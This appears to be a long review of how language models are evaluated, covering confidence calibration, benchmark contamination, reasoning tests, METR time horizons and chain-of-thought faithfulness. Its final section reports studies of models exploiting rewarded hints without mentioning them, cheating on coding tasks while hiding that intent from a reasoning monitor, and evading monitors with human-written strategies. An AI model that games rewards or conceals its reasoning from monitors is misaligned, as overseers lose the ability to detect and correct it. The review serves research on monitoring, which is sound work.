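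Before any reasoning, the distilled model's confidence was the best of the three at predicting which problems the model would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.64. The reinforcement-learning model scored 0.32, which is worse than chance, because its confidence tended to be higher on the problems it failed. After the reasoning was complete, the reinforcement-learning model's confidence was the most useful of the three. A majority vote among all its solutions got 57.4% of the problems right, and a vote among only its most confident 10% got 62.8%. The same filter reduced the accuracy of each of the other two versions by about five points. A single calibration score for each model would not have shown this change in ranking. The exact figures are uncertain because two of the four tests have only 30 problems each.

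### Model size when confidence is a stated percentage

Most users don't see token probabilities or 50 repeated answers, so the confidence a model states matters more in practice. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude from their 200 private questions that larger models are better calibrated, because the larger model of each generation had the lower Brier score, but their other figures complicate this conclusion.

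| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
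| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than the smaller Sonnet 4.5 but a worse ECE. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, although the difference between the Gemini models is within the variation between runs. The larger models' better Brier scores in these pairs come from accuracy and discrimination.

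Results from the GPT-5 family give another reason for doubt. If each model had always reported its overall accuracy as its confidence, Nano would have scored 0.208 and GPT-5 at standard effort 0.179. Their actual scores were better by 0.075 and 0.062, so varying confidence between questions helped Nano, the smallest model, more than it helped GPT-5. Part of Nano's improvement comes from the scoring rule, because Nano refused 18.7% of the questions and each refusal counted as a guess with 25% confidence.

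Asking a model for a range is a stricter test of its stated confidence. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it only between 9% and 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. However, Opus's estimates were also more accurate, with a typical error of about 23% of the true value, compared with about 90% for Haiku. A range of the same width is more likely to contain the true value when the estimate is closer to it. Larger models therefore make fewer confident errors, but the evidence that they judge their own errors better is weak.

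### The hard-easy effect

Difficulty complicates all these comparisons, because the same model can look overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on logic problems from law-school admission tests, where models averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and school reading questions, all the models except the smallest were underconfident. They made this comparison only after seeing the results, and the tests differ in more than difficulty. In their LifeEval test, models give the probability that an estimate of a person's age at death is close enough. This test provides stronger evidence because the task stays the same while the difficulty changes.

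A regression of overconfidence on the difficulty of the LifeEval questions measures how well models adjusted their confidence. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the true probability, and about 1 means that it does not respond to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996, with an average confidence of 80%. The six chat models averaged 0.73 and the five reasoning models 0.17.

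Models tend to be more overconfident on harder tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models on standard and hard tasks, and confidence minus accuracy was higher on the hard tasks for every model. For the Claude model, it rose from −3 points (slight underconfidence) to 20 points (clear overconfidence). *BAS* (2026) reports near-zero ECE for large models on multiple-choice medical questions and severe overconfidence on contest mathematics. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o was more accurate than a small Mistral model, but also much more overconfident when it was wrong.

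However, models are not always overconfident on questions they are unlikely to get right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models mostly reported 25% confidence, the chance of a random guess being right, and were right more often than that. Such questions obviously require a guess, whereas a logic problem with a hidden trap can look just like one the model can solve.

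On unfamiliar judgements, a model's confidence can also fail to discriminate between right and wrong answers at all. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six leading models on identifying an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between the models, so a stated confidence of 90% was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

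### Longer reasoning

The clearest benefit from reasoning training appears in LifeEval. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same pre-trained base and gave almost equally good estimates, but R1, the reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.124 for V3. Across all 11 models, the correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Michael and colleagues asked every model to work step by step, so the prompt alone does not explain the difference. However, the test suits reasoning models because a model that remembers something about life tables can calculate its chance of being right, which few other questions allow.

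Increasing the same model's reasoning effort has a smaller and less regular effect. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was 0.121 at high effort. The differences in ECE are within the variation between runs. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort made the intervals wider but, averaged over nine reasoning models, had no significant effect on how often they contained the true value.

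Their comparison also shows how a small reasoning budget can distort results. At the lowest setting, DeepSeek's reasoning model left 88.8% of the questions unanswered because it used up its budget first. The questions it did answer were easier than average, so its typical error was 6% at low effort and 24% at high effort, even though longer reasoning had not made it worse at the same questions.

When confidence is measured by how often a model's answers agree, written reasoning can improve accuracy but worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on school mathematics problems when they wrote out their working. For example, if 20 of 50 attempts reach the correct answer and the other 30 are spread over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right but its measured confidence is only 40%. Post-trained models that wrote out their working were also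 underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder competition-style ones.

The results on reasoning conflict less when we consider each confidence signal separately. Reasoning helped models state probabilities they could work out, but it did not consistently help when they lacked a fact, such as a health statistic, that longer reasoning cannot supply. It also broke the mechanism that makes sampled answers calibrated, which depends on the model anticipating its answer.

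A model's written reasoning can also sound less sure without the model being less confident by one internal measure, which may mislead readers who take hesitation as a sign of doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version fine-tuned on long reasoning examples. On graduate-level questions, the median length of the written reasoning grew from about 800 to 7,300 tokens, and its decisiveness, rated by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Confidence calculated from token probabilities rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. The study compared wording with internal confidence, not with correctness, and its three measures of internal confidence often disagreed about the same text.

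### Why models guess instead of abstaining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that false statements result partly from pre-training and partly from the way developers grade models. Their argument about pre-training compares writing a valid statement with recognising one. Imagine a test that mixes valid statements with an equal number of plausible errors. If E is the set of plausible errors, a language model can serve as a classifier by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

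generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual share of the data.

The formula follows from the two mistakes a classifier can make. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If the classifier rejects valid statements, a calibrated model must still give rejected statements about the same total probability as the data does. Each valid statement among them gets at most 1/|E|, which adds up to only a little, so most of that probability goes to errors.

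For example, a birthday the model has never seen has one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365, so the classifier rejects every date, including the correct one, and is wrong on half of the mixed test. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is how often a random date would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues extend this to facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A well-calibrated model can therefore still make many false statements. It could avoid them by answering "I don't know", but ordinary pre-training data does little to encourage that answer.

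Post-training could teach models to abstain, but most benchmarks reward guessing. A model that can correctly answer 60% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest scores about 70%, while an equally capable model that abstains on the rest scores 60%. Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for ordinary benchmarks state a penalty for wrong answers, using the threshold rule described under abstention above. They prefer this to adding separate hallucination tests, which would leave the incentive to guess in most benchmarks.

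The argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A grader that counts only right answers gives an answer the same score whether the model states 95% confidence or 40%, so it doesn't reward overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point to another cause. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the reward models used in post-training often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct.

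Current models also abstain more often than we would expect if they had only an incentive to guess. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini gave no usable estimate for 21% to 34% of the questions, and most such replies across the models were refusals or requests for clarification. Penalizing errors also has limited value unless a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, a stricter threshold makes the model abstain more often, but not specifically on the questions it would have got wrong.

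### Correcting and training confidence

Some overconfidence is easy to correct afterwards. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction, which widens intervals according to past errors. They set aside 30% of each model's answers on each dataset and divided each error by the width of the stated interval. They chose q so that about 95% of these ratios were at or below it, then replaced each remaining interval with the estimate plus or minus q times the interval's original width. If q is 2, an estimate of 20% with an interval from 18% to 22% gets a new interval from 12% to 28%. The adjustment brought most combinations of model and dataset close to the 95% target. The method requires known answers to similar questions, and it doesn't improve the estimates.

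Developers can also train a model to report better confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a method by Damani and colleagues. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and receives

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best report is c = p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by finding the most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

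A logarithmic penalty would also reward honesty about a given answer, but it would create a perverse incentive. The expected reward for an honest report would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. A model could then do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which earns exactly 0.

The RLCR reward may improve calibration without improving discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before RLCR training, three small models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model that reports "30%" once in a thousand answers gets very little feedback on that report. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLCR lowered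 its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. Between an easier and a harder mathematics test, accuracy dropped by 39.1% but average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to show the model a wide range of confidence values first. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average over all 50 is 0.6, the same as the success rate. The model learns its reasoning only from the correct answers, but learns confidence from both. They report that this preparation improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, with similar accuracy.

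It is less clear what a model learns from such training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On topics left out of the training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training, when the models stated their confidence as a number, to 0.73 afterwards, when a probe produced the confidence estimate.

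They then compared confidence with the consistency of each model's answers. Consistency is 1 if all the probability falls on one option and 0 if it is spread evenly across the options. Consistency usually rises with accuracy, but a model that always picks the same wrong option has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

Yax and colleagues found that on medical topics absent from its training, one Qwen model's confidence tracked its consistency more closely than its accuracy (correlations of 0.94 and 0.81). The model was badly overconfident on many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its confidence tracked accuracy more closely (0.99, against 0.84 for consistency). Models' confidence began to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. It began to track accuracy later, and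 only for questions similar to those in training.

This helps explain how a model trained for calibration can score well on a benchmark and still miss the errors that matter most. Consistency is a good proxy for accuracy in a base model whose repeated answers are calibrated, but a worse one after post-training has made the model repeat one answer more often than the evidence justifies. The experiment used fairly small models that answered without written reasoning, so it does not show whether the largest reasoning models also learn consistency in place of accuracy.

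### Forecasting

Models cannot have memorised the answers to questions about future events, so testing them on such questions removes one source of doubt. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses these questions to compare AI forecasters with people. Professional forecasters won its early tournaments, but newer models have since replaced the ones they beat.

Metaculus usually scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, multiplied by 100. On that scale, a lead of 20 points per question would mean that the leading team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than its rival did. This score, like the Brier score, rewards both calibration and discrimination, so a tie between bots and professionals would not show that they are equally well calibrated, because the bots could be slightly worse calibrated but better at finding relevant information.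 Combining several forecasts also cancels some of their individual errors, so a single bot may be less reliable than a team of bots.

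## How the quality of reasoning is measured

Calibration measures compare a model's confidence with the correctness of its final answers, regardless of how it reached them. Researchers who study reasoning ask whether the final answer is right, whether each step is valid, whether the model can also solve altered versions of the problem, and whether its written reasoning reflects how it produced the answer. A single score often does not separate these questions. A model that gets 90% on a set of school mathematics problems may have worked out every correct answer, or it may have recalled some from its training data or reached some through invalid steps.

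| Question | Usual test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | Benchmark with an answer key | Whether the model had seen the questions or used invalid steps |
| Is each step valid? | Step-level grading, proof checkers | Whether the steps address the problem that was meant |
| Does the skill carry over? | Altered or longer versions of known problems | Whether other changes would cause failure |
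| Does the working reflect the cause of the answer? | Inserted hints | Whether the working omits other influences |

### Final answers, contamination and saturation

Most benchmarks grade only the final answer, because a program can compare a number or an option letter with a key at almost no cost. The score is misleading if the model has already seen the questions. This problem, called contamination, arises when the training data contain test questions or close copies of them. If a model can solve a share a of such problems and has memorised the answers to a typical share m of the test, its expected score is

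score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that can solve 60% of the problems and has memorised 20% of the answers will therefore score 68%.

Developers can search their training data for copies of test questions, but a search for exact text misses paraphrases and translations. A held-out test, which its makers keep private, gives better evidence. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K questions, which suggests memorisation. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

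A held-out test is hard to keep private, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Testers can instead use questions written after the model's training ended, such as those from a new mathematics contest, but each contest supplies only a few.

Even a clean benchmark stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning the best models all score close to the maximum. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 95.2% for GPT-4o, 95.1% for o1-mini and 94.9% for o1-preview. Chance could explain those differences. On similar problems with an irrelevant sentence added, the three models scored 63.1%, 66.0% and 77.4%.

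Benchmark makers often respond to saturation with harder tests that have far fewer questions. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual error bars are much too narrow on such small tests. For example, if a model solves all 30 problems in a contest, the standard formula gives an error bar of zero. But a model that solves 91% of such problems in the long run would also get a perfect score about 6% of the time.

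### Grading the steps

Step-level grading marks each line of the working. It can detect a right answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out, and it shows where a wrong answer went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in model-written mathematics solutions. They used these to train a second model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and they scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities. If the second model gives each step of a 20-step solution a 98% probability of being correct, the solution scores 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67.

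They then generated 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the grader to choose one. The chosen solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained only on final answers. The judgements about steps therefore contained useful information that the answer key lacked. But a trained grader can make mistakes, and human experts are expensive.

Early reasoning models did far worse when experts graded their working than when only their final answers were checked. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Most earned less than 5% of the points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter. Several of the low-scoring models had done well on contests that require only a numerical answer. In July 2025, however, systems from OpenAI and Google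 DeepMind each earned 35 of the 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad with written proofs.

A proof checker removes the need to trust a grader's judgement. In Lean, the most widely used checker for this purpose, the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A fluent but invalid argument fails because the kernel checks only the formal steps.

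Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. If someone defines a term wrongly, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A reader therefore has to check the statement and its definitions, and confirm that the proof adds no extra axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps. These checks take much less time than reading the whole proof.

Models can now produce machine-checked proofs of major theorems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, with versions in Lean. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find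 the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs show that no formula-like procedure with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent.

A formal proof checker shows whether a finished proof is valid, but not how often the model's ordinary reasoning is valid, because a system can discard any number of failed attempts before one passes. Most reasoning about medicine, law or business also has no formal version to check.

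### Altered problems: GSM-Symbolic

A model that has learned a method should still succeed when the names and numbers in a problem change. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested this in 2024 by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each, for 50 test sets of 100 questions. They also made versions with extra conditions, and a set called NoOp that adds a statement that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 25 models they tested.

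| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 (9B, chat version) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B, chat version) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

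In one NoOp problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 190, but o1-mini and a Llama model both subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement generally did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

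Mirzadeh and colleagues' evidence from questions with new names and numbers is weak. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, object that the statistical test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact. Phi-3-mini's score fell by 4.3 points, from 85.0% on those questions to an average of 80.7% over 50 sets of altered ones. The average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the fall looks large by comparison, but the original score has a standard error of about 3.6 points because it comes from only 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, although they defend their own assumptions.

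The variation between the 50 sets is also unsurprising. Gemma 2's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, but the standard deviation of its scores was 3.0 points, less than the 4.1 or so expected from randomly sampling 100 independent questions at 79% accuracy. Still, it shows that the model solves some versions of a problem and fails others, which we would not expect from a pupil who had mastered the method.

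For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was toward the high end of the scores on new versions. Contamination would explain this, but the consistency across models doesn't settle the matter, because they all answered the same 100 original questions and any peculiarity of those questions would affect all of them. The new versions also tend to contain larger numbers. A reanalysis that allowed for differences between questions found significant changes for only 8 of 20 open-weight models.

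The NoOp results are much harder to attribute to chance, since even o1-preview scored about 15 points lower than on the versions with only new names and numbers. But some of the added statements are arguably ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably wonder why the question mentions the donation. A model trained on school problems, where nearly every number matters, may have learned to use every number, which is a weakness but a narrower one than an inability to reason.

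o1-preview also scored slightly higher with two more conditions than with none, while the three small models in the table lost between 47% and 62% of their accuracy. The general conclusion about language models was therefore already a poor fit for the strongest model in the 2024 tests, and it fits models that can write new, machine-checked proofs even less well.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

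*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), by several of the same researchers, tested models on puzzles that get harder in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of N disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river. Models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

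On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as a limit on how far the models' reasoning could scale.

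Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the scoring was at fault. Some of the river puzzles had no solution because they had six or more pairs and a boat for three people. A model that recognised this would still have scored zero. Lawsen also argued that a full list of moves can exceed the output limit, and that models did well when asked for a program that prints the moves. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that contained errors, but the point about unsolvable puzzles is correct.

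The output limit explains less of the failure, because the models were already failing at around 8 to 10 disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,500 to 10,000 tokens. The list would not exceed the 64,000-token limit until 13 disks, when 8,191 moves at about ten tokens each would take about 82,000 tokens.

Small slips better explain part of the collapse. A model that gets each move right with 99.9% probability will complete 8 disks without a mistake 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. Its score falls almost to zero even though its accuracy on each move has not changed. Slips do not explain why the reasoning became shorter, which may mean that the models stopped attempting long lists of moves.

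Later experiments partly support both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit. The models still failed at around eight disks. They solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but these puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because a boat for four people allows a simple repeated pattern for any number of pairs.

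Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a small model the strategy, asked for one move at a time in separate calls, and corrected slips by voting between repeated answers. The result shows that software can fix unreliable execution, but not that the model could have organised the task alone, since it was given the strategy. The original puzzles combined planning and execution in one score.

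### Time horizons

The nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. To set a task's length, METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates.

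The model attempts each task six times with access to software tools. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

The number k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the ratio is 1 and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. The model usually works several times faster.

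The horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points imply that k is about 0.81, from which we can calculate the rest of the curve.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
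| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises because the curve is shallow. Making a task ten times shorter improves the odds of success only about 6.5 times, while going from a 50% to a 99% success rate requires odds 99 times better. The last three rows are extrapolations, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

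*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the short end of the curve. A reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a small change in the required success rate can change the horizon a lot between 2 and 30 minutes.

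A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its chance of success on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in which group could delegate much longer work than the 80% horizon suggests.

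The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the harder tasks because the old set had become unreliable above 16 hours. For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

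The growth rate of the horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Such an error shifts all the models' horizons together, so it has little effect on the trend. The main exception would be a bias that grows with task length, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

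It is less clear how far the horizons apply to other work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people who set the times did not know the project beforehand, so a 27-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer could do in 27 hours than to what an experienced employee could. Epoch AI found that AI progress has recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for reinforcement learning.

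METR's November tests also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But performance on the design tasks is improving too, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models.

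Results from real workplaces support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. These gaps are a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of an ordinary job that someone can hand over to a model. They do not measure error in METR's own results, because the estimates were converted from a capability index and the companies measured different tasks.

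### Whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

A model's written reasoning can have valid steps and reach the right answer but still give a false account of how the model got there. To test whether the account is faithful, researchers usually record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

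Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For more troubling cues, such as answers that the model appeared to have obtained without authorisation, the figures were 20% and 29%. Unfaithful working, which left out the cue, was longer on average than faithful working, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

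Some answers change by chance, and the researchers corrected for this. Let n be the number of options, p the share of answers that switch to the hinted option and q the share that switch to any other option. If chance switches are spread evenly, the share of switches to the hinted option that the hint caused is

1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

With four options, p = 30% and q = 10%, about 5 of the 30 percentage points are switches that would have happened without the hint, so the hint caused five-sixths of the switches. A model that mentioned the hint in 25% of all switches would get a corrected faithfulness score of 30%.

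Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where hints pointed to wrong answers that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, but much less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that a preference for "yes" came before the reasoning. This pattern appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. These rates are not comparable with those from the hint test,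 because that test counts only cases where a known influence changed the answer.

Written reasoning can still be useful for monitoring when a model scores low on the hint test. A model can copy a hinted option letter without any working, so it has no need to write about the hint, but it may need written reasoning to carry out a complicated plan. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue that safety depends mostly on cases where the model needs written reasoning. They found that models could hide their intentions from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

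Deng, Von Arx and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. They replaced simple hints with hints that a model could use only after solving a puzzle. The models then almost always revealed in their reasoning that they were using the hint. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI later found that a monitor could usually detect misbehaviour from the reasoning of leading models, and that longer reasoning generally made detection easier. A model's written reasoning can therefore reveal a lot about difficult, multi-step behaviour, but an influence can't be ruled out just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

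Written reasoning can stop being useful for monitoring a model if training penalises what the model writes. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed that intention in its reasoning.

Google later found the same effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent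 in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

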